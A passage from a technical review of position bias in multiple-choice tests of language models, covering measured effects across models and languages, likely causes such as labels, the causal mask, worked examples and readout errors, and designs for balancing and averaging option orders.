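| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 16.1 (7.0–27.5) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 (2.6–29.5) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.6 (1.3–7.0) |
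| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 8.9 (6.7–12.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 (1.6–3.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 9.2 (4.1–20.8) |

Li and colleagues concluded that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model has the widest range when answering directly, but the trend with size is weak among the others. Qwen3-235B has a wider range than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) has a wider range than DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion).

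Written reasoning made a more consistent difference. Without examples, it narrowed the range for six of the eight models, left it unchanged for GPT-5.2 and widened it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues also tested the two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's scores more even across the four letters. DeepSeek-V4's scores were already nearly even, and thinking mode slightly lowered its accuracy.

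A narrower range may only mean that a model guesses less often, not that its preference is weaker. Researchers would need to compare the skew with and without reasoning to tell which is true.

Worked examples widened the range of direct answers for three models, most of all for the smallest, and narrowed it for the other five. When the examples included written reasoning, most models had ranges below 2 points, but GPT-5.2's rose to 8.1, its widest in English. A model with a narrow range in one prompt format may therefore not have a narrow range in another.

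The widest ranges for the stronger models came from the translated tests. GPT-5.2's range was 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English. Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic but below 4 in the other three languages. These tests had only 1,425 questions per language, but chance doesn't explain gaps this large. For a model that averages 80% and guesses the rest, chance alone would produce a range of about 1 point, and occasionally 2. The smallest ranges, such as DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 points in Spanish, could be chance.

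Simple guessing also doesn't easily explain the Chinese result. Even if every guess were the same letter, GPT-5.2 would have to guess on at least 21% of the questions to produce a range of 20.8 points. The range could also come from a strong letter preference that overrides partial knowledge, or from a fault in the readout, such as the scoring program often failing to recognise one of the letters in a Chinese reply. Checking the replies by hand would show which explanation is right. Until then, the result doesn't prove that the model has a strong preference in Chinese, but it does show the risk of testing in only one language.

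For most models, the questions were easiest when the correct answer was at A. The Iranian and Colombian exams had the same pattern, though those results are averages over thousands of people.

### Unchanged averages in a law school test

The guessing model predicts that shuffling the options should leave the average score unchanged if the published keys are balanced. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides a good test. Ku gave eight models that reason before answering 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled.

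| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Items that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

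No average moved by as much as one point. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of no effect, because the sample may be too small to detect one. Ku therefore also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. A model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2.

For GPT-5, the interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.3, so it passes easily. Ku ran three equivalence tests on each model. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three, the other three strong models passed one or two, and the two small models passed none. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B's interval runs from about −2 to +3.6. So many of its answers changed that, with 1,037 questions, the interval would have been too wide to pass even if its two scores had been identical.

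Ku also used a newer LSAT, released after the models' training data ended, but it had only 77 questions. On that test, shuffling appeared to raise the score of DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B by almost 12 points. Shuffling hardly changed the same model's score on the 1,037 questions, so the increase was probably due to chance.

The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost. Ku interpreted this as a sign that their answers varied at random and not because of position. But a strong position preference would also produce about equal gains and losses on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. The LSAT's correct answers seem to be spread this way, since the strong models were nearly always right and used the five letters about equally often.

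Ku also asked each model every question five times without shuffling, and the results are better evidence for Ku's interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions. On each of the other 65%, at least four of the ten possible pairs of answers must differ, so at least 26% of all pairs differed. This is close to the 29.7% of items that changed between right and wrong after shuffling. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the figure for pairs includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Still, random variation could explain much of what looks like an order effect.

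A stable average can also hide systematic changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social groups in which one of the three options was "unknown". The share of "unknown" answers in one fixed order differed by only 0.21 points from the average over all three rotations. Yet the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer on 7.8% of the questions, depending on the order. It chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95.3% when it came later.

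### What a near-perfect score can hide

The equivalence test shows that shuffling does not affect the leading models' average LSAT scores, but the models could still have a position preference. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the five-option questions, so it would be guessing on about 1.5% of them. Even if it always guessed A on those, moving every correct answer to the same letter could change its score by at most 1.5 points.

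Tamba (2026) argues in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* that high scores on MMLU can hide position bias. Tamba asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, questions from five MMLU subjects in all 24 answer orders. The 24,000 prompts work out at 50 questions per subject for each model. A model with 96% accuracy would get only about two of those 50 wrong in a typical order, too few to reveal a pattern, which explains why Tamba could not detect a bias when accuracy was above about 95%. The leading models score higher than that on MMLU, so Tamba concluded that a missing signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

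Tamba's lower limit of about 60% is less secure. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan and colleagues stored the weights of Qwen3-0.6B with 4 bits each instead of 16, a common way to save memory. Accuracy fell from 49% to 35%, and the letter preference became far stronger. For the four letters to be equally common, 53% of the compressed model's answers would have to move to another letter, compared with 15% before compression. A strong preference can therefore be easy to detect well below 60% accuracy. The effect of compression was smaller for Qwen3-1.7B, where the same figure rose from 7% to 12%.

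Tamba found two patterns among the models with a detectable bias. Some weaker models showed a steady decline from A to D, while others showed a drop at D. The drop at D resembles the results from Colombia, but with only four models, the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Researchers can avoid the ceiling by using harder questions or by making the questions unanswerable. Ovcharov gave three models only the options from 400 legal questions, moving the correct option to each of the four positions in turn. The average score over the four positions was within 2.2 points of the score in the printed order, as the guessing model predicts for a nearly balanced key.

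A third way is to use questions that have no correct answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gives models five courses of action to choose from in an international crisis and shuffles the options in every run. Over 29,580 answers about escalation, a Claude model chose the option at A 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had no preference. It chose each of the other four positions between 18.8% and 20.0% of the time. The standard error is 0.23 percentage points, so the preference for A is very unlikely to be chance. With 500 answers, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and a researcher would probably have missed the preference.

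## Why a model's answer moves with the order

Flip rates and placement ranges show how much a model's answers depend on the order of the options, but not why. The cause could be the option letters, the way the model processes text from start to finish, the arrangement of the wrong answers, a pattern in the worked examples or training data, a fault in how the model's answer is read out, or memorization of the published test. Several of these can affect the same model at once. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed, but many experiments change two at once.

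### Letters and places

Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that letters were a main cause, because the unevenness of GPT-3.5-turbo's scores almost disappeared when they removed the letters. When they tried other labels on MMLU, the unevenness was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 3.8 with digits, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with letters in brackets. These results are harder to interpret because they show the size of a preference but not its direction. A lasting preference for one position would look the same as a new preference for one of the digits. Some of the 20 models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, also kept a marked preference without letters.

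Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the test with scrambled letters and judged the result inconclusive, because the change in unevenness varied widely between models. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favoured some symbols over others, and shuffling the symbols changed the preference unpredictably.

Ovcharov recorded which position each model chose, as well as how uneven its scores were. The models saw only the answer options from the 400 legal questions described earlier, labelled with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. The table shows how often two of the models chose a given position.

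| Model and place | Latin letters | Cyrillic letters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first place | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, last place | 41.5% | 47.7% | 31.0% |
| Nova Pro, first place | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first position equally with all three series of labels, which suggests that the position matters here rather than the label. But its preference for the last position was 17 percentage points weaker with digits than with Cyrillic letters. Each share has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. These results fit Ovcharov's description of the preference as "positional first and token-dependent second". The evidence comes from only two models, because GPT-5.6, the third model tested, had almost no preference.

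Nowak and colleagues combined their identical dashes with written answers in a format they call Matched-and-Dashed. The model writes out its chosen option, and a small program finds the option closest in meaning to what the model wrote. They compared this format with ordinary lettered questions for 13 open models on five benchmarks, moving the correct answers to each position in turn. On average, the variance of a model's scores across these orders fell to a third, so the standard deviation fell by about 40%. On MMLU-Pro, however, the variance did not fall.

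Marking the options with dashes instead of letters lowered accuracy little, if at all. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the 13 models averaged 73.9% with letters and 74.3% with dashes when the worked examples stayed as published. On MMLU-Pro, the average was 3.6 points lower with dashes.

Matched-and-Dashed changes both the labels and the form of the reply, so these results do not show that the letters caused two thirds of the variance. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem when they removed the letters. Nowak and colleagues separated the two changes on their nonsense questions, where blind guessing scores 25%. With letters, the models averaged 67% because they could copy the pattern in the worked examples, and with Matched-and-Dashed they averaged 35%. Both changes reduced the scores, but having the models write out the option reduced them more than replacing the letters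 with dashes, so letters seem to matter most when the model has to answer with one.

Palmer and Sauer found that people also avoid the ends of a list less when the labels have no natural order, so label preference has at least a partial human counterpart.

### What a model can use when it processes an option

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token by drawing on others through a mechanism called attention. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask limits attention to earlier tokens. In the counting item, the model therefore processes answer A (75) without access to the other answers, and answer D (23) with access to the three before it.

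The mask can have a large effect on scores. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) compared prompts that put background text before the question and options with prompts that put it after them. Models scored over 14 points higher when the background text came first. The paper traces the difference to the causal mask, which prevents a model from using later text when it processes the options. The study changed the order of the prompt's parts rather than the order of the options, but the mask also applies within the list of options.

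Models also receive information about order through position encoding, which in effect numbers the tokens. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, changed both the attention mask and the numbering so that the order of the options could not affect the answer. They numbered every option from the same starting point. They also let prompt tokens attend to one another in both directions, except that tokens in one option could not attend to tokens in another. Without that restriction, the input would not show which words belonged together, and "Paris is great, London is awful" would be the same input as "Paris is awful, London is great".

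They tested each change on Gemma 2B, a small model, after a short round of further training (fine-tuning) on the same kind of questions. The table shows the model's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Which tokens a token can attend to | Numbering of tokens | Average over all orders | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ones only | Ordinary | 55.2% | 23.7% |
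| Earlier ones only | None | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| The whole prompt | Ordinary | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| The whole prompt | None | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| The whole prompt | Restarts for each option | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| The prompt except other options | Restarts for each option | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The first three rows show that either the causal mask or ordinary numbering is enough to make the answers depend on order. When both are removed, the two scores are identical. As with other strict scores, the 31-point gap in the first row does not measure a preference for any particular position.

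This experiment shows how the order of the options affects a model's answer, but not why a model comes to prefer A or D. A model that receives no information about the order cannot respond to it, whatever it learned in training. Removing that information did not reduce accuracy, which is the more informative result. Across five base models and four benchmarks, the order-blind versions had a higher average score than the ordinary ones in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and Egressy and Stühmer trained each model separately for each benchmark, so the result may not hold for a large general-purpose model.

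A model can also be sensitive to order without a causal mask. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that scores each option instead of writing an answer. They tested it on 951 questions with the options in several orders, then fine-tuned it in three ways on the same 2,818 training examples. They also gave each version 12 options with identical descriptions and compared the probabilities it assigned to the most and least favoured positions.

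| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Most to least favoured place |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 4.9 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned with options in a fixed order | 11.4% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled options | 7.2% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned with options processed in parallel | 0.5% | 1.2 to 1 |

Like Set-LLM, the parallel version starts every option at the same position number and prevents the options from attending to one another. This almost eliminated the answer flips.

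Shuffling the options during training had a smaller effect than the table suggests. The flip rate fell by 18.6 points with shuffling, but it also fell by 14.4 points without it. When Khan and L repeated the training with different random starting points, the flip rate averaged 8.5% over four runs with shuffling and 11.3% over three runs without it. The two groups overlapped, as the highest rate with shuffling was 9.6% and the lowest without it was 8.6%.

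Higher accuracy helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning worked so well. Accuracy rose from 69% to about 86% in all three fine-tuned versions, so the model was unsure less often. In the released model, 54% of answers flipped in the least confident third of questions and 8% in the most confident third. When the options were identical, the model trained on shuffled lists still favoured some positions. Its training had mainly made it rely more on the options' content, and the preference remained where the content gave no guidance. A language model wrote and checked all the questions, so real test questions could give different rates.

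The strength of a model's preference for a position can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave the small model Gemma 4-e4b two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the prompt. If the two words were otherwise equally likely, it would give the first document's word a probability of 54% in the version with the weakest effect and 71% in the version with the strongest. The test used documents rather than lettered options, and only 13 pairs of words, but the result suggests that a preference measured with one prompt may be stronger or weaker with another.

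The closest human counterpart is a candidate who reads down the list and stops early. But a person can return to option A after reading D, while a model with a causal mask cannot revise its processing of A after reading D. Anything the model writes after the list can still draw on all the options, which may be one reason why written reasoning narrowed the placement range for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested.

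### The wrong answers around the key

People find an item harder when a strong distractor comes before the key. The causal mask is a reason to expect a distractor's position to matter in models too, because a model processes the key with access to the distractors before it but not those after it. We can't tell from the mask alone whether an early distractor would raise or lower accuracy.

Researchers who move the key usually give little attention to where the distractors go. Suppose an evaluator wants to move the key, 76, to the end of the counting item, whose published order is 75, 76, 22, 23. The method in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) swaps 76 with 23, giving 75, 23, 22, 76. Ovcharov's method keeps the distractors in their original order, giving 75, 22, 23, 76. If the order of the distractors matters, the two methods could produce different scores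 even with the key at the same letter.

Rotating the list also does not balance how often each distractor comes before the key. Over the four rotations of the counting item, 75 comes before the key three times, 23 twice and 22 only once. If 75 is the strongest distractor and lowers accuracy more when it comes before the key, the rotations will make the item look harder than it would over all 24 orders.

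A direct test would keep the key in place and move only the distractors. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, six for each position of the key. Differences between the averages of these four groups measure the effect of the key's position, and differences within a group measure the effect of the distractors' arrangement. An evaluator who has already run every order can do this analysis without new data. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka came close to this test when they swapped the key with its strongest distractor, but the swap moved both options at once. No experiment described here isolates the effect of the distractors' arrangement in models.

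### Patterns in worked examples and training data

A model may choose a letter because the correct answers in its worked examples had that letter. Nowak and colleagues tested this on real questions by moving the correct answers in CommonsenseQA to each of the five positions in turn. In one version, they also moved the correct answers in the five worked examples to the same position, and in the other they left the examples unchanged. The table shows the average score of the 13 models over the five positions.

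| Format | Examples left alone | Examples match the test items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 73.8% | 80.4% | 6.6 points |
| Dashes, with the option written out | 74.3% | 74.8% | 0.5 points |

In the matching version, the correct answer was in the same place in every example, whether or not that place had a letter. The models still gained much more when they could copy a letter, so they had mostly picked up the correct answer's letter rather than its position.

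The models used the pattern in different ways on the nonsense questions. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the earlier answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B did not mention them but still scored well above chance, so its written reasoning did not reveal what had influenced its answers. Gemma-3-27B gained less from the pattern, and its gains were less consistent.

Training data could have the same effect on a larger scale if some letters are correct more often than others. Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data, such as the four original LLaMA models. If uneven letters in the data were the main cause, these models should have preferred the same letters, but their preferences showed no consistent pattern. This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, since models of different sizes can learn different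 things from the same data. LLaMA-30B also avoided C without worked examples but favoured it when given five.

People may also learn to prefer a position during a test, though the experiments by Wevrick and Carnegie described earlier disagree.

### When the recorded answer is not the model's answer

An evaluation can show an order effect even if the order never changes which option the model chooses. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in any order, but the scoring program misreads 3% of its replies as A, whatever they contain. If every correct answer is at A, the recorded score is 0.97 × 90% + 3%, or 90.3%. If every correct answer is at another letter, the score is 87.3%, so the scoring program alone produces a placement range of 3 points.

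Early studies often took the most probable first letter as a model's answer instead of reading its written reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that this method had produced most of the evidence for order effects, and compares the first letter with the answer the model writes. According to Nowak and colleagues, it found that the two can disagree in models trained to follow instructions. It concludes that such models are more robust than people think. Some of the large effects in the 2023 studies may therefore come from the method and not be present in the answers users would have received.

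A model that writes out its reply can work out the correct option and then give the wrong letter, as Gemma-3-12B did in one example from Nowak and colleagues. Asking for the option's text avoids that mistake but makes the answer harder for a program to extract. The program's main search pattern found the answer in at least 95% of replies for most models, but in only 73% for one DeepSeek model. For another 17% of that model's replies, the program used the last sentence instead.

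Ovcharov tested the effect of one such fault, which could make the original scoring program misread a reply with a comment in brackets between the word "Answer" and the letter. A corrected program gave the same result as the original for all 32,512 replies in a later run of two Claude models, so the fault did not explain the models' preferences. Answers can also be missing for technical reasons. Of 71 calls to Pixtral Large that returned no letter, 67 failed because the server was limiting traffic.

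In the later run, some answers also changed with the service running the model, regardless of option order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers to all 8,128 items when Ovcharov repeated the prompts on the same service. But its answers to 5.3% of the items differed between Amazon's service and Anthropic's, although its score changed by only 0.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed on 6.7% of the items. An evaluator who ran the original order on one service and the shuffled order on another could mistake these changes for an order effect.

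### A remembered order

Public test items often end up in training data, sometimes together with their answers. A model could then have memorised that the answer to a certain question is C, or memorised the whole list of options in its published order. Similarly, a human candidate may have seen a leaked answer key, which is one reason to print test booklets in several orders.

If a model has memorized the published order of the options, its score should fall whenever they appear in a different order, even if the correct answer keeps the same letter. The drop should be larger on public items than on new ones, and the model should not favour any letter in general.

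A simple check is to compare a model's score in the original order with its average score when the correct answers are all placed at A, then all at B, and so on. The table shows this difference, calculated from the scores published by Zheng and colleagues and by Nowak and colleagues. A positive figure means models did better in the original order.

| Benchmark | Models | Reply | Original order minus average of placements |
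|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6 from 2023 | Letter | +0.2 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 13 open models | Letter | +0.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 13 open models | Written option | 0.0 points |
| GPQA | 13 open models | Letter | +1.7 points |
| GPQA | 13 open models | Written option | −0.1 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 13 open models | Letter | +6.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 13 open models | Written option | +7.5 points |

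Models show little sign of remembering the option order in MMLU or CommonsenseQA, although both had been public for years. The small advantages of the original order when models reply with a letter could come from remembered letters, or from correct answers that happen to be at letters the models favour. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* likewise reports that scores in the original order were very close to the average of the four placements.

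On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 12 of the 13 models scored higher in the original order than on average over the ten placements when they replied with a letter, and all 13 did when they wrote out the option. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58% in the original order and averaged about 42% over the placements. Memorization of the original order would explain such a widespread drop, which is hard to attribute to a bias against a few letters.

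But this does not prove that the models memorized the items. Nowak and colleagues also moved the correct answers in the worked examples, so two things changed at once. That step raised scores on CommonsenseQA, so it could explain the gap only if it lowered them on MMLU-Pro. Moving the correct answers in the test items also breaks up options listed in numerical or other logical order, though doing so on MMLU barely lowered the six older models' scores. Nowak and colleagues attribute the result to the models' reliance on position and to the structure of MMLU-Pro, and they did not test whether the models had seen the items. None of these explanations predicts that Qwen3-30B would lose nothing with letters but 4.3 points with written options, as it did.

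Researchers can also test directly whether a model remembers the test items. The questions that Ovcharov used had been public since July 2024, and some models chose the correct answer surprisingly often without seeing the question. Ovcharov therefore hid one distractor from each item and asked the model to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wording of distractors, so knowing the law helps little with this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the distractor almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that they had seen some of the items. But when the question was hidden, they scored no higher on the items they could reproduce than on the rest. The test also doesn't detect whether a model remembers the order of the options, and a model could remember the correct letter without remembering any distractor.

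A better test of remembered order would compare how much reordering the options lowers scores on public items and on new ones. The drop for each set is the score in the original order minus the average score over the reordered versions. Some of the reorderings should keep the correct answer at its original letter, which removes any effect of letter preference. The new items should also follow the same conventions as the public ones, such as listing numbers in ascending order. Otherwise, shuffling would lower scores more on the public set even if the model remembered none of it.

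Such a test needs many items. If there are 1,000 public and 1,000 new items, and reordering changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of them, the comparison has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That is small enough to detect a memory effect of 3 points but not one of 1 point. In the image identification study described earlier, GPT-6 Luna's advantage in the original order was 1.1 to 1.5 points. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 8,000 items in each set, more than most new tests contain.

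### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause leads to a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others. Most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

| Cause | Distinguishing prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Label preference | The favoured option changes when the labels change but the places do not | Moderate; the effect seems strongest when the model must reply with a letter |
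| Position in the text | The preference survives new labels and disappears when the model processes the options in parallel | Strong in small models; no such intervention on a leading model |
| Distractor arrangement | Answers change when only the distractors move | No isolating experiment in models |
| Uneven letters in worked examples | The preference follows the letter of the correct answers in the examples | Strong; a gain of 6.6 points on CommonsenseQA with letters and 0.5 without |
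| Uneven letters in training data | Models trained on the same data share a preference | Weak; the original LLaMA models had no consistent pattern |
| Readout errors | The effect disappears after a correct reading of the same replies | Clear in individual cases; no effect in the large run that Ovcharov checked |
| Remembered order | Every departure from the published order lowers the score, and more so on public items than on new ones | Little sign on MMLU and CommonsenseQA; an unexplained gap of 6 to 8 points on MMLU-Pro |

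## How to choose, balance and average option orders

An evaluator who calls the model once per item has to pick an option order for each item. With several calls per item, the evaluator has to decide which orders to use and how to use the answers. Exam boards similarly have to choose where the correct answers go on a printed test, and test researchers disagree about whether to balance those positions or leave them to chance.

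### Balanced keys and random keys

Without guidance, test writers put too many correct answers in the middle. The usual remedy is to balance the key by giving each letter a similar number of correct answers and avoiding long runs of one letter. Hundreds of item-writing guides advise on where to put correct answers, according to *Item-Writing Guidelines on Response Option Placement* (Lions, Blanco and colleagues, 2024). The aim is to avoid giving clues by accident.

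In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) argue that balancing the answer key itself gives test takers clues. Suppose a section of 20 questions has exactly five correct answers at each letter, A to D. A candidate who knows this and is sure of 19 answers, only four of them D, can tell that the last answer is D without reading the question.

Real keys are less regular than this, but still regular enough to exploit. Until 1999, Israel's testing institute used each of the four answer letters four to nine times in a 25-question section, and never used the same letter more than three times in a row. Only about 17% of random keys would have satisfied these rules. The makers of the SAT, an American college admission test, kept their policy secret, so Bar-Hillel and Attali inferred it from ten published tests. The keys to those tests had no runs of four or more identical letters, whereas random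 keys would have had about seven.

A candidate can use this by answering every question they know in a section, counting how often each letter appears among those answers, and choosing the least common letter for all the remaining questions. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated this strategy on the ten SATs, where most questions have five options. A candidate who knew 70% of the answers guessed correctly on 30% of the remaining questions, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score, depending on how much the candidate knew.

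No such strategy works against a random key, because the positions of the other correct answers don't help predict the next one. The Israeli institute switched to random keys because of this work. But randomising makes scores depend more on chance. In the Colombian entrance exam, applicants whose booklet happened to have more correct answers at D scored slightly lower in mathematics.

The argument about clues applies to a model if the items share a prompt or if the model can keep notes between them. A model that gets each item in a fresh context, without notes, has no record of its other answers to count. Worked examples need similar care. For instance, if an evaluator avoids giving a question the same correct letter as the last example, the model could rule out one option without reading the question.

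An evaluator who uses fresh contexts can therefore balance the key safely, but gains little by it. For the earlier test-taker, who knows 60% of the items and guesses A, B, C and D in the proportions 40/30/20/10, a random key on a 200-item test gives the expected score a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Balancing the key reduces this only to 0.4 points, because the evaluator can balance it across all 200 items but not across the 80 that the test-taker doesn't know.

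### Six designs for a four-option item

Balancing within each item is more reliable. This means showing the item in several orders so that every option appears equally often at every position. Rotations do this with the fewest orders. The table compares rotations with five other designs.

| Design | Calls per item | What it removes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published order | 1 | Nothing, though the score is comparable with older ones | Any advantage from the published positions or from remembering them |
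| One random order per item | 1 | Any systematic advantage from the published order | How often answers change; some luck remains |
| Key at each position | 4 | The effect of the key's position on the average score | Effects of where the distractors go |
| Rotations | 4 | The same, and each distractor also visits every position | Changes that happen only in other orders |
| An order and its reversal | 2 | A steady drift in preference from A to D | A preference for the ends or the middle |
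| All orders | 24 | Every effect of option order on the average | Nothing about order, but it costs six times as much as rotations |

As the number of options grows, testing every order takes far more runs than testing only the rotations. An item with ten options has ten rotations but more than 3.6 million possible orders.

Rotations miss some changes because they keep the options in the same sequence, except where the end of the list wraps around to the start. In every rotation of the counting item, 76 comes directly after 75 unless 75 is last. The 24 orders of four options form six groups of four rotations, and an evaluator who rotates the published order uses only one group.

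In the comparison from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* described earlier, rotations detected a flip rate of 37.7%, slightly higher than four orders chosen at random (35.7%) but lower than all 24 orders (47.2%). About one in ten of the items that were stable under the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orders. Rotations ranked the models almost exactly as all 24 orders did, so they are good for comparing models, but they cannot show that an answer to a particular item is stable.

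Averaging a model's probabilities over rotations of the answer options reduces the effect of the starting order but does not remove it. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan and colleagues compared the answers from averaging over four rotations of the original order and four rotations of the reversed order. The two answers differed on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 42% and 28% when each answer came from a single order.

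In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) propose putting correct answers more often in the positions that a model avoids, rather than balancing or randomizing them. They measure the model's position preference using prompts with no content. In a preliminary experiment, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when correct answers appeared only in its least favoured positions.

This design is informative as a near-worst case, but it gives each model a different test. Suppose two models know 60% of the answers and guess the rest, one evenly and the other in the proportions 40/30/20/10 across the four letters. Both average 70% over the rotations. If the design instead places the correct answer at each letter with probability inversely proportional to the model's preference for that letter, the second model's guesses succeed only 19% of the time and its score falls to 67.7%.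 The second model loses marks for its letter preference, although both models know the same amount.

### Why more orders barely improve the estimate for new items

Suppose a model averages 70% accuracy on a 200-item test over all option orders. It gets 60% of the items right in every order, 20% wrong in every order, and the remaining 20% right in half of the orders.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which items are in the test and a part that comes from different answers to the same item. Most of Wang's examples concern a model's own randomness, but the formula also works for random orders:

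variance of one answer = variance between items + variance between orders

The 20% of items that depend on order each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other items have none, so the variance between orders averages 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per item. The variance between items is the average squared distance of each item's success rate (100%, 50% or 0%) from 70%, which is 0.16. The total is 0.21. With one random order per item, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.21/n, where n is the number of items. Using k random orders per item divides the 0.05 by k but leaves the 0.16 unchanged.

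| Items and orders | Calls | Noise from order, in points | Standard error for new items, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one random order each | 200 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 200 items, four random orders each | 800 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 200 items, all 24 orders | 4,800 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 800 items, one random order each | 800 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Asking each item in four orders halves the noise from order but reduces the standard error for new items only from 3.2 to 2.9 points. Even all 24 orders leave it at 2.8, because repeating the same 200 items doesn't remove the chance that a different 200 would be easier or harder. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model would do on similar questions should use 800 calls to ask 800 different items once each, if that many exist. Repeated orders are worth the money when items are scarce or when the evaluator wants to measure the order effect.

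The 0.8 assumes four independent random orders, but rotations can do better. If success on an uncertain item depends only on the correct answer's position, the model gets that item right in exactly two of the four rotations, so no noise from order remains.

Averaging reduces only the errors that vary between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random errors, which shrink as an evaluator adds runs, from errors caused by fixed choices such as the scoring method, which do not. Running a test ten times in its published option order therefore reduces the effect of the model's randomness but keeps any advantage that this order gives.

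Evaluators can average over other parts of the prompt in the same way as option order. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues) combined six option orders with different labels, separators and instructions, with and without worked examples, which made more than 6,500 versions of each question. An evaluator cannot run them all, but can choose the option order and the instruction wording at random for each item. The mean score across items then averages over both choices without extra calls.

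### Comparing two models

Averaging over orders matters more when two models are compared on the same test. Suppose both models have the pattern described above on the same items. If each takes a separate test of 200 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.6 points with one random order per item and 4.2 with four. If both take the same test, the difficulty of the items cancels out and only the noise from order remains, so the standard error is 2.2 points with one order and 1.1 with four.

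Real models don't answer exactly the same items correctly, so the gain is smaller than this. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for statistical significance when they were given separate problems and answered each one once. When they were given the same problems and several answers to each were averaged, the required difference fell to between 2 and 4 points.

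Using the same orders for both models usually helps too, but not always. If both models favour the first position, an order with the key first helps both, and the effect cancels out of the difference between their scores. If one favours the first position and the other the last, that order helps one and hurts the other. In the example, a shared random order could reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to zero or raise it to 3.2. Giving both models all four rotations avoids the problem, because each model gets every item with the key in every position.

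For longer lists, Khan and L drew six random orders of 12 options and used them for every item and every model. This doesn't balance the positions, but it prevents one model from getting a luckier set of orders than another.

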